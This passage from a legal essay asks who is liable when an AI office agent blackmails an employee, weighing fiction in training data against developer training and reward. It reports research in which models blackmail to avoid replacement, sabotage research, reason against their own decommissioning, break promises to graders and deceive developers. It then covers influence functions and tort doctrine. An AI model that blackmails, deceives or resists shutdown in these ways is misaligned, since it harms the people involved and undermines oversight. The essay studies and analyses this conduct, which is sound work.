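After post-training, the model trained on extra negative text made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. Whatever the reason, a plaintiff cannot assume that more hostile text in the corpus means a more dangerous product.

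Timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added negative text only in a final stage that made up about 1% of the training, misaligned choices on the article questions rose to 73.5%. After post-training the figure was still 43%, compared with 34% for ordinary text. The developer, not the ship story's author, decides when a model trains on each text.

### What the test questions leave out

The models in the experiment only had to pick a letter in a multiple-choice question that already spelled out the harmful action. The freight company's agent had to notice the affair in a mailbox, see that it could be useful, write a threat and send it, when it could have done any number of harmless things instead. The 45% is therefore not a forecast of how often an office agent would misbehave.

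The models were also too small to do an office agent's job, and their post-training did not include the long trial-and-error phase that leading developers now use. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each version, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

Part of the gap between 45% and 31% may come from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. This bias was strongest in the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so the bias does not favour either kind of answer. But it still pulls scores towards 50%, which is what a model choosing entirely by position would score, and it would have raised the score of the model trained on ordinary text the most.

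The blocklist removed news, research and commentary along with the fiction, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the stories alone. A side experiment suggests that effect may have been small. The researchers added positive fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and it worked far less well than documents that simply described AI systems behaving well in dangerous situations. They thought fiction might be too diluted, since most of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. If bad examples work the same way, a dry article about a blackmailing computer would influence a model more than the ship story did.

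### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues studied blackmail itself, in models much closer to the freight company's agent. They started with three explanations. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned in pretraining.

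They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, without tools such as email. That had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

In a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the instructions gave it a name other than Claude. This fits the theory that post-training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude, and that under a different name the model reverted to behavior it had learned earlier. But it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, and the test concerned sabotage, not blackmail. The test also could not show which texts that earlier behavior came from.

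The researchers then trained models on new documents. Some explained the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and others were stories about AI systems that behaved as it describes. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning.

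This is good evidence that text can change whether a model blackmails people, but much weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from. The researchers wrote that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they never trained a model without science fiction or compared its effect with that of news reports, research papers or crime novels.

A remedy's success does not show what caused the misconduct. In another experiment, they trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and received thoughtful advice. The conversations contained no fiction and no AI in trouble, but a small set of them reduced misconduct across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. By the reasoning that blames science fiction, one could equally conclude that Claude blackmailed people because it had seen too little advice of this kind.

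Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a public post in which Anthropic said of the blackmail that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse". That claim rests on a limited test. The researchers gave several versions of a small model more reinforcement learning and found that the models' conduct improved. However, they used only training tasks meant to teach harmlessness, which they had expected to help. The result is weak evidence about the effects of training for coding and other skills, so the second of their three explanations remains more open than the post implied.

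The model's written reasoning does not establish the source of its conduct either. In one example, Claude was assigned the goal of serving American interests and reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". That looks like planning towards a goal, which a machine could do without ever having seen a story about HAL. But a model imitating a machine from such a story might write the same words.

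### Reward as the cause

Sam Marks worries that developers accidentally reward cheating, which suggests a rival explanation for the misconduct. Reinforcement learning may teach a model a more general habit of working out what will score well with its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The misconduct would then come mainly from the developer's scoring rather than from novels in the corpus.

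In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, tested whether reinforcement learning produces that habit. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. Then they gave the copies false beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

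Next, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The researchers found a similar pattern when a model could falsify reports, though in some of their coding tests this dependence increased only slightly or showed no clear increase.

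The documents described what each side wanted and never how an AI had behaved, so the late copy was not simply imitating a dishonest machine. Text still played a part, because the documents gave the model its beliefs about the grader. Reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to act on those beliefs. Both explanations can therefore be right. Pretraining may teach a model many ways to behave, including blackmail, and rewards may determine which it uses.

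Højmark and colleagues did not test blackmail, and a released model would normally have had safety training. Their result makes reward a credible cause of dishonest conduct, but it does not show that reward caused the threats in Anthropic's scenarios. This uncertainty is a bigger problem in a suit against an author than in one against the developer. The employee has to rule out reward as the real explanation to win against the author, but could win against the developer without knowing whether the text or the rewards were to blame, because the developer chose both.

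### Estimating the effect of one story

Retraining the agent without the ship story could show whether the story affected its conduct. But this would take about as much computation as the original training, and the difference might be too small to detect. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining the model.

Call the ship story *z* and the blackmail email *z′*. The story's influence on the email is

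I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text, often averaged over the text's tokens. It is high when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient, ∇L(*z*), lists, for each of the model's weights, how quickly the loss on the story would rise if that weight increased slightly. ∇L(*z′*) is the same list for the email. The raised T means that the two lists are combined by multiplication and addition into a single number, which is large when the changes that help a model predict the story also help it write the email.

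H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, takes account of all the other text. The more the loss on that text would rise if a weight changed, the less one story can move that weight.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula. Training is a search for the weights with the lowest average loss. If the story counted for a small amount ε more in that average, the best weights would shift by about −H⁻¹∇L(*z*) × ε. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(*z′*) gives the change in the loss on the email. Removing the story from a corpus of *n* texts means setting ε to −1/*n*, which raises the loss on the email by about I(*z*, *z′*)/*n*. A positive score therefore means that the story made the email more likely.

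If L is the loss on the whole email, a story that doubled the email's probability would have an I/*n* of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If I/*n* were 0.00001, removing the story would make the email about 0.001% less likely. In a corpus with billions of documents, the value for an ordinary story is likely to be much closer to 0.00001.

The formula also applies only to the exact wording of one email, so the same threat in different words would have a different score, although the employee cares about the threat and not its wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by scoring training examples for their effect on a trait, such as "evil" or a tendency to flatter, and then checks the ranking by retraining.

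### HAL and the man in the desert

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, and the highest-scoring passage they found for the largest model came from a story in which HAL seems lonely and the crew prepare to leave it behind. This is probably the best evidence that a particular published story contributed to a model's talk of self-preservation.

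The next passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and watching a snake, with no machine involved. Models can evidently learn about wanting to survive from stories about people, and no developer could remove all such stories. For a much smaller model, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another about an Israeli coalition government. Both passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's reply but were unrelated to its meaning.

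The researchers also found that influence was usually spread over many passages. They saw role-playing of this kind as imitation rather than sophisticated planning, which supports Anthropic's later theory. But they searched only part of the corpus, and they calculated the scores for the pretrained model, although the assistant that gave the reply had been trained further. The scores therefore leave out the further training, which is when a developer does most to shape an assistant's character.

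### How reliable the estimates are

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it. Developers normally stop earlier, and many sets of weights may do equally well. The Hessian for a model with 6.9 billion weights would have 6.9 billion rows and columns, far too many to compute with, so researchers use an approximation.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that, for these reasons, influence scores poorly match what happens when someone retrains a model. The scores approximate the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model while keeping it close to its present state. Factual cause depends on what a model would have done if it had never trained on the story, so an expert witness who relied on an influence score would be answering a different question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites recent findings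 that the scores can correspond only weakly to the real effects of changing a language model's training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter check in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus without any of the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Because they knew roughly which sentences had made the difference on those questions, they could test whether the influence scores identified them.

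The scores did well on one pattern, the use of words like "few" after "there are", which appeared in up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences. For words like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. The scores also did poorly on facts. In the better of two corpora, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned only one.

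These were small models, and grammar is very different from blackmail. But Sindlinger and colleagues recount a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A method that often fails to find the source of a simple fact should not be trusted to find the source of a threat. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

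*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether data attribution methods outperform keyword search. An author sued because of an influence score from one of these methods could reasonably question whether the score is better evidence than a search for the word "blackmail".

The method has worked better with small, specialised datasets. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to 45% of a broad set of questions, many unrelated to careers. The researchers scored each example's influence, removed some examples and retrained the model twelve times for each comparison. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a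 fifth at random barely changed the rate, which indicates that the scores reflected real differences between the examples.

Those results would still give a plaintiff three problems. A random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced at least as much misconduct as the full set, so no single example was essential. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an expert could not study a freely available model and assume that the same texts had influenced the freight company's agent. And Paulo and colleagues could not explain why the influential examples had more effect than the others. The examples were about careers, not hostile machines, which is another reason to doubt that only stories about AI can make a model behave badly.

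### Whether the text doubles the risk

Many American courts use a rule of thumb from cases about drugs and chemicals. A plaintiff has to show that exposure to something more likely than not caused an illness. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people get the illness without the exposure and 20 in 1,000 get it with the exposure. Half of the exposed patients would have become ill anyway, so the chance that the exposure caused any one patient's illness is 50%. More generally,

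probability of causation = (R − 1) / R,

where R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The result exceeds 50% only if R is more than 2. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit applied this test to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and rejected the claims of two children with birth defects because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the exposure is text about AI. On the article questions, R is 45/31, or about 1.45, which gives a 31% probability that the text caused any particular misaligned choice. On the textbook questions, R is 40/22, or about 1.8, which gives a probability of 45%. Neither probability passes the test, even though both reflect the combined effect of all the text about AI that the blocklist caught. After post-training, R falls to between 1.1 and 1.5, depending on the questions and instructions.

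These ratios could understate the effect on something as rare as blackmail. A rate of 31% can only about triple before reaching 100%, whereas a rate of one in 10,000 can rise much further. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Before post-training, text about AI multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by 1.8 on the article questions and by 2.4 on the textbook questions. If it multiplied the odds of blackmail by 2.4, the risk would more than double. But the agent the employee encountered had been through post-training, after which the odds ratio is below 2 in every version of the test.

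There is almost no chance of tracing the harmful conduct to the ship story alone. The blocklist removed about 46.5 billion tokens of web text. If the story was 10,000 tokens long and every removed token had the same effect, the story would account for about 0.000003 percentage points of the 14-point difference on the article questions. Tokens surely differ in their effects, but the story would need to be hundreds of thousands of times more influential than average to add even one point. Text that someone planted to create a backdoor could be an exception, because the behaviour might not exist without it.

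In a 1992 case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's highest court declined to treat a doubling of risk as a strict requirement and let a jury consider a smaller increase together with other evidence. Some courts also have special rules for harms with many small causes. But a plaintiff would still need other evidence pointing to the particular text, such as a distinctive phrase that the agent had copied from it.

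A claim against the developer does much better under the same test, which here compares the agent as the developer trained it with an agent trained more carefully. In the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, models blackmailed 65% of the time without the new documents and 19% of the time with them. That makes R about 3.4, and the probability that the missing training caused a particular threat about 71%. The positive text in *Alignment Pretraining* gives a similar ratio after post-training, 33.5/9.3 or about 3.6. The developer would have difficulty arguing that better training would have made no difference, though it could still argue that it was not careless, because nobody knew of these methods when it trained the agent.

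Courts use the doubling rule because nobody can rerun a patient's life without the drug. A developer can come much closer to that with an agent. It could train one version without stories about hostile machines and another with better safety training, give each the freight company's emails a thousand times, and count the threats. The main obstacle is cost. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, which at $3 an hour would be $60,000, and a leading model costs vastly more. Even retraining models to check the influence scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, took about 5,700 hours. The employee could not pay for such an experiment on the agent itself and would not have the training data. A developer that publicly blames fiction has the data, and a court could fairly ask why it had not run the comparison first.

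## Whether the harm was foreseeable and whether training breaks the causal chain

Even if a text influenced the agent, the text's author or the developer would be liable only if the harm was foreseeable and no superseding cause intervened. Courts judge foreseeability as of the time the defendant acted. In the Paducah case, the Sixth Circuit declined to use hindsight, because the fact that a harm happened does little to show that anyone should have expected it.

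Judge Boggs traced Kentucky's approach to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway employee pulled a passenger onto a departing train, and the passenger dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over a set of scales, which hit Helen Palsgraf on the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because its employee could not have expected that helping a man onto a train would hurt her. The ship story's author is in a similar position, having written it in 2011, when the AI industry barely existed and 15 years before the office employee was harmed. But the developer sold its agent for use in offices, so it should have had office workers in mind.

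In Kentucky, the judge decides whether a harm was foreseeable enough to create a duty, and the jury decides whether it was foreseeable enough for proximate cause. If the judge finds that an author owed no duty, the case doesn't reach a jury.

### The game companies' defences

The Sixth Circuit thought Carneal's reaction to *Doom* too unusual to anticipate, since millions of people had played such games without shooting anyone. A developer has, in effect, a single reader, because every copy of its agent runs on the same weights, and it can study that reader before selling it. Suppose the agent makes a threat in one of every 1,000 cases in which somebody tries to replace it and it knows a damaging secret. The chance of seeing at least one threat in *n* separate trials is

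1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 trials. The makers of *Doom* could not have run any such test on Carneal. Tests are imperfect, because a model may notice that a scenario is artificial, but a developer that ran none can hardly call the agent's behaviour idiosyncratic.

This defence also protects authors less than it used to. Models routinely learn patterns from their training text, so an author in 2026 cannot call that a freak reaction. The author still cannot predict whether a particular story will change any model's conduct.

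The game companies could also assume that other people would obey the law, partly because the threat of punishment deters most crime. A court cannot imprison an agent, and it has no savings to lose, so a developer has no comparable reason to expect an agent to behave well. An author can more reasonably assume that developers will take care. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, as the Sixth Circuit quoted it, people have much less reason to expect deliberate wrongdoing than carelessness. A developer can be careless without committing a crime, so the assumption protects an author less than it protected the game companies.

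Boggs also worried that making the companies pay would imply that Carneal was not entirely responsible for the murders. The blackmail example involves no criminal whose guilt an award of damages could seem to lessen, so sparing the developer for this reason would leave nobody to blame. The argument is relevant when a person uses a model to commit a crime.

Finally, the companies had never heard of Carneal. The Sixth Circuit contrasted them with defendants who knew that a particular person was dangerous. It also mentioned *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that therapists may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens. A developer can know its model better than a therapist knows a patient, since it chose the training and can repeat the same conversation as often as it likes. The author does not know the model. Neither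 the developer nor the author knows who the employee is, which could matter under *Tarasoff*. But in the cases about blasting caps and guns, the defendant had to know about the dangerous recipient and did not have to know about the victim.

### What a developer can expect of its model

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour, while the companies that could learn to predict it have little incentive to try. People assume that someone who speaks fluently also has common sense, and they extend this assumption to models. But models make mistakes that a person would not. For example, Claude stocked tungsten cubes when Anthropic had it run a small office shop as an experiment. Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour unless a company produces evidence about its own system.

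Developers can foresee, Rane writes, that "AI systems will reflect patterns from their training data". One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. Someone who took one of those photographs could not have foreseen the mistake, which researchers discovered by inspecting the trained system. Similarly, a pattern in stories about AI exists across the whole collection, and no single author can see it.

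Rane's claim that a model will reflect the patterns in its training data is too broad to settle a case by itself. A corpus contains kindness, fraud, surgery and blackmail, so no one can predict from that claim alone which conduct to expect. Rane concedes that it is often unclear how or why a model learned a particular bias. If such a general warning were enough to make a harm foreseeable, every author would foresee every harm. The warning is more useful to a developer, who can follow it up with tests.

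Rane's proposed presumption that AI behaviour is "foreseeably unforeseeable" has a similar problem. If a developer is liable for every surprise because surprises are to be expected, foreseeability no longer limits liability, and the rule is effectively strict liability. In an ordinary negligence case, a court would have to ask whether the developer should have anticipated threats in particular.

Some of the questions Rane proposes for courts would help with that, including whether the company tested a representative sample of real uses, whether it suppressed unpleasant results and whether a person could override the system. A developer that had tested its office agent only as a chatbot would struggle to show that its tests represented real uses.

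Rane also writes, mistakenly, that the companies behind the main closed models do not publish tests of how their systems could go wrong. Ramakrishnan cites several such tests from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From 1968 to 2026

In his 1968 novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Arthur C. Clarke imagined HAL, a machine that kills people, but that is different from foreseeing that a company would train a machine on the novel. There was no web to crawl, and nobody had built a program that learned how to behave from fiction. Clarke could easily have argued that the harm was unforeseeable, however often HAL appears in later research.

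A blogger in 2015 knew that search engines copied web pages, and might have read about experimental programs that imitated text. But OpenAI did not announce GPT-3 until 2020, after training it mostly on crawled web pages, and agents that could run an office mailbox came later. Some bloggers around 2015 warned that advanced AI might deceive people. They generally expected it to do so because deception would serve its goals, so their warnings do not show that they foresaw any effect of their own posts.

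A safety researcher in 2026 can foresee much more, knowing that crawlers collect papers and that text about AI has changed models' conduct in experiments. This makes the researcher easier to accuse of having expected the harm than any other author in this comparison. But a court applying Colorado's test, as in the Columbine case, would also weigh the usefulness of the research and the burden of not publishing it, and both favour the researcher.

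Developers learned about the danger in stages. The influence scores that pointed to a story about HAL came out in 2023. Ramakrishnan cites tests from December 2024 in which models tried to deceive their developers to avoid retraining, and the blackmail tests from June 2025. He also quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers acknowledged seeing models lie to users about finishing tasks and get around constraints.

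A developer that sold an office agent in early 2025 could argue that published research had shown deception but not threats against office workers. The outcome might depend on how a judge described the harm, because deliberate misconduct by an agent was foreseeable by then but blackmail over an affair perhaps was not. After June 2025 this argument is nearly hopeless, because the published scenarios closely match the employee's case. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers dispute what such artificial tests show. This dispute may affect how likely a threat seemed, but an inexpensive precaution can be worthwhile even if the harm is improbable.

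The 2026 findings matter more to breach than to foreseeability because they concern where misconduct comes from and how to remedy it. A developer could foresee blackmail without knowing its source, just as a restaurant can foresee food poisoning without knowing which supplier's lettuce is contaminated.

An author usually acts once, by publishing. American libel law generally treats a web page as published when it first appears, so the time limit for suing does not restart with every visit. A court could similarly judge foreseeability as of the date of publication. A developer makes a new decision each time it updates its agent, sells it to another customer or keeps it running after learning of a danger, so even if it trained the agent carefully in 2024, it may be careless in keeping it running in 2026.

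### Who has to act on published findings

Published findings increase what the law can expect developers to foresee, even if they did none of the research. For example, a reasonable seller of office agents keeps up with published tests of such agents.

The findings change authors' responsibility much less than developers'. In the Columbine case, research on violent media did not create a duty. The AI experiments concern whole classes of text, so they give writers even less to act on. A developer can respond by changing how it trains its models, but an author could do little except withhold a story, and the next model would still learn from all the other stories.

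Holding researchers' own warnings against them would also be unwise, because reporting a danger would then increase their legal risk. Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. Rane hopes for the opposite and expects companies to publish their test results to overcome the proposed presumption. This could work if courts also examined what a company did about the results. Publication alone should not protect the company, because the employee did not choose the agent and has probably never read its test results.

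### The rules on later acts

The Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out when a later act relieves an earlier wrongdoer. Section 442 lists what a court should consider:

- whether the later act brought about a different kind of harm
- whether it seems extraordinary in retrospect
- whether it was independent of the situation the defendant had created
- whether a third person did it
- whether it was wrongful and made that person liable
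- how blameworthy that person was

Under section 443, a normal consequence of the situation the defendant created does not relieve the defendant of liability. Under section 447, someone else's carelessness does not either, if the defendant should have expected it or a reasonable person would not have found it highly extraordinary.

Under Section 448, someone else's deliberate tort or crime normally relieves a defendant of liability if the defendant's carelessness only provided the opportunity for it, unless the defendant should have realised that someone might take that opportunity. Under Section 449, a defendant remains liable if the likelihood of the later act is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless, even if that act is a crime. California's highest court applied this rule in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), a suit against a bar owner who had served a drunk driver.

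Juries find these rules difficult. In *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (Connecticut Supreme Court, 2019), for example, a taxi driver left his cab unattended in a high-crime area with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana stole it, hit another car, drove onto the pavement to get away and severely injured Brenda Snell. The jury found that the driver's carelessness was a proximate cause of her injuries, but also that the accident was outside the risk he had created. The court held that these findings contradicted each other and ordered a new trial.

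The Restatement (Third) of Torts drops the word "superseding" but leads to much the same results, according to H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a note in an online casebook. Under section 34, a defendant is liable only for "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious".

*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) describes a car that stalls on a railway line because of a manufacturing defect. An enraged train driver has time to stop but deliberately runs it over. Under section 34, the car's maker escapes liability because nobody makes cars carefully to guard against such events. The same would be true if a sinkhole had swallowed the car, so the driver's malice does not matter in itself. Wright's *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* instead treats superseding cause as a separate limit on liability.

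### The developer's decision to train

The ship story's author can point to the developer's decision to train on the story, which fits section 442 well. The developer made that decision independently and can be liable if it was careless. The decision also made a different kind of harm possible, because a model, unlike a magazine story, can search someone's email. In 2011 almost anyone would have found the decision extraordinary.

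The decision applies less well if the author published the story in 2026. Training on web text is now routine, and under section 447 a developer's carelessness does not relieve the author of responsibility if it was foreseeable. Section 34 helps the author even less. If publishing the story was careless because a model might learn blackmail from it, then blackmail by a model is the risk that made publishing careless. The author would do better to argue that publishing the story was not careless, or that authors owe no duty to people whom models harm.

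A data curator is less able than an author of the same period to argue that training breaks the causal chain, because curators often supply text for developers to train on. The developer cannot argue this at all, because training on the text was its own decision.

### The agent's decision to send the threat

The developer might argue that the agent's decision broke the causal chain. Under the rule the Connecticut Supreme Court quoted, a superseding cause must produce the injury without the defendant's carelessness contributing to it, or it must be the "culpable act of a human being who is legally responsible". The agent's threat fails both tests, because training made the agent ready to make threats and the agent is not a person the law can blame or hold liable. Half of section 442's considerations also assume a third person who can be at fault.

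Calling the threat a force instead of a person's act would not help the developer, even though Connecticut had historically applied the doctrine to forces of "nature, man or beast". A storm can relieve a careless builder of liability because the builder did not make the storm. The agent is more like a guard dog that its owner trained badly, whose bite the owner could not treat as an independent event. The label also makes no difference under section 34, which covers both natural forces and independent acts, because a threat is exactly what a careful seller of office agents would guard against.

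Rane mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Rane objects to treating AI systems as responsible because companies could then blame something that nobody can punish.

The developer has a better argument if, as Ramakrishnan thinks, an agent can have intentions. An agent that weighs its options and chooses to blackmail someone looks more like an independent wrongdoer than a dog does. But the doctrine relieves the first wrongdoer partly because someone else is responsible, and here no one else would be. The developer's argument would be stronger if the law let agents own property and made them pay for the harm they do.

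### Instructions from the freight company

Suppose the freight company had told the agent to let nothing interrupt its work. That instruction would be careless, but it would rarely relieve the developer of responsibility, because customers often write poor instructions.

A customer that changes the model may bear more of the responsibility. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly adapts the model to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. He doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

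A manager who orders the agent to blackmail an employee is much more likely to count as a superseding cause, because the manager is a person, acts deliberately and can go to prison. In a Kentucky case that the Sixth Circuit discussed, the court held that a drain cleaner's manufacturer could not have foreseen that an attacker would spray it in someone's face. An AI developer would find it harder to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because several leading companies promised the US government in 2023 to test their models for it. Under section 449, the manager's crime would not protect a developer whose carelessness consisted of ignoring the likelihood of such orders.

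But Ramakrishnan points out that misuse is much harder to foresee for the developer of a general-purpose model than for the maker of a specialised system, because the general-purpose model has so many possible uses. He quotes a comment in the Restatement (Third) about roadside advertisements. A good advertisement may distract drivers, and some of them may crash, but a judge should first decide whether the advertiser owed anyone a duty. The comment treats selling cars and guns the same way.

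Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should not be liable just because its model sends email very efficiently, even though that ability would help someone spread malware. The case is stronger against a developer whose agent obeys an explicit order to blackmail someone, because honest customers would lose nothing if the agent refused.

### Expected copying and the duty of care

A plaintiff suing over a story published in 2026 could argue that training does not break the causal chain from author to victim, because everyone now expects developers to copy text from the web. Under section 449, if an author was careless because models might learn from the story, the fact that a model did learn from it does not relieve the author of liability.

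The passage of time might not help the author either. Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, discuss a shop owner who remained liable after several people had intervened over many months. The court held that the owner's "active force" had not yet "come to rest". One could say the same of a story that developers keep using to train new models. But Knobe and Shapiro find the court's test impossible to understand, and doubt that the judge could have used it to reach the decision. Such cases suggest that judges may first decide who ought to pay and then describe the causal chain to match.

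The plaintiff's argument also assumes that the author was careless, but foreseeability alone does not create a duty. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a woman who meets a date at a bar where her violently jealous ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks. The ex-boyfriend turns up and beats the date. She could have foreseen the attack, but Iowa's highest court ruled for the defendant on similar facts. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a case in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing.

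Goldberg and Zipursky object that, under the Restatement (Third), making it easier for someone else to commit a wrong counts as ordinary carelessness. They consider this a proposal to change the law, not a description of it, and find that courts impose liability for such conduct only on narrower grounds.

The later history of *Vesely* supports them. In 1978 California's legislature overrode the decision and declared that drinking alcohol, not serving it, is the proximate cause of injuries inflicted by a drunk person. Drunk driving was still just as foreseeable, but the legislature made a different choice about who should pay.

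This reply seems right for ordinary authors. Publishing a story is lawful and useful, its effect on any model is probably tiny, and the author has no say in how a company trains or tests its agent. The reply does not cover someone who plants text to corrupt a model, because that person wants the training to happen.

It also does not protect the developer in the blackmail example. Goldberg and Zipursky discuss people who stay in the background while somebody else commits a wrong, and nobody else committed one here unless a manager ordered the threat. The developer's own machine harmed a bystander, which is the kind of accident that negligence law ordinarily covers. But the Restatement sections that Goldberg and Zipursky discuss concern physical harm, so the employee would still need the wider duty that Ramakrishnan proposes.

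## How responsibility could be divided among many contributors

A plaintiff who proves duty, breach and causation may win against several defendants at once. Suppose a jury in the blackmail case blames three companies: the developer for poor testing, a software firm for installing the agent without limiting what it could send, and a data vendor for skipping the screening it had promised. The employee's loss is $200,000, made up of $80,000 in lost pay and $120,000 for distress.

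Under comparative fault, a jury can assign a percentage of the fault to each responsible party, including a careless victim. For example, it might assign 60% to the developer, 30% to the installer and 10% to the vendor. The American Law Institute, the body of judges, professors and lawyers that writes the Restatements, describes comparative fault as almost universal in the United States.

### Who pays when one party cannot

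Under joint and several liability, the employee can collect the whole $200,000 from any of the three companies, and the one that pays can then recover the others' shares from them, which is called contribution. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The choice matters mainly when a company can't pay. If the developer is bankrupt, the other two have to cover its $120,000 under joint and several liability, but the employee loses that amount under several liability.

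States disagree so much about this that the American Law Institute set out five alternative rules. The table applies them to the example, assuming the developer pays nothing and the other two companies split any joint debt in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Installer pays | Vendor pays | Employee goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Several | $60,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
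| Joint and several, with an insolvent party's share reallocated | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several only for parties above a threshold, here 50% | $60,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Joint and several for lost pay, several for distress | $96,000 | $32,000 | $72,000 |

Reallocation gives a different result from ordinary joint and several liability mainly when the victim was partly at fault, because the victim then bears part of the missing share. California uses a version of the last rule. Arizona has mostly moved to several liability, and the State Bar of Arizona warns lawyers about fairly recent cases that still refer casually to "joint" liability.

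Joint and several liability protects an innocent victim, but it can be very hard on a minor contributor. If a vendor was 10% responsible for an employee's $200,000 loss and an installer was responsible for the rest, the employee could demand the full $200,000 from the vendor and leave it to pursue the installer. An author held responsible for a millionth of the loss could also face a demand for the full amount.

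A developer may be unable to pay. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle Megan Garcia's suit and four others. Investors once valued it at $1 billion. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, put its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

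A developer can run out of money for ordinary business reasons before an injured person wins a judgment. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" as causes of the bankruptcy, and relays a report that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

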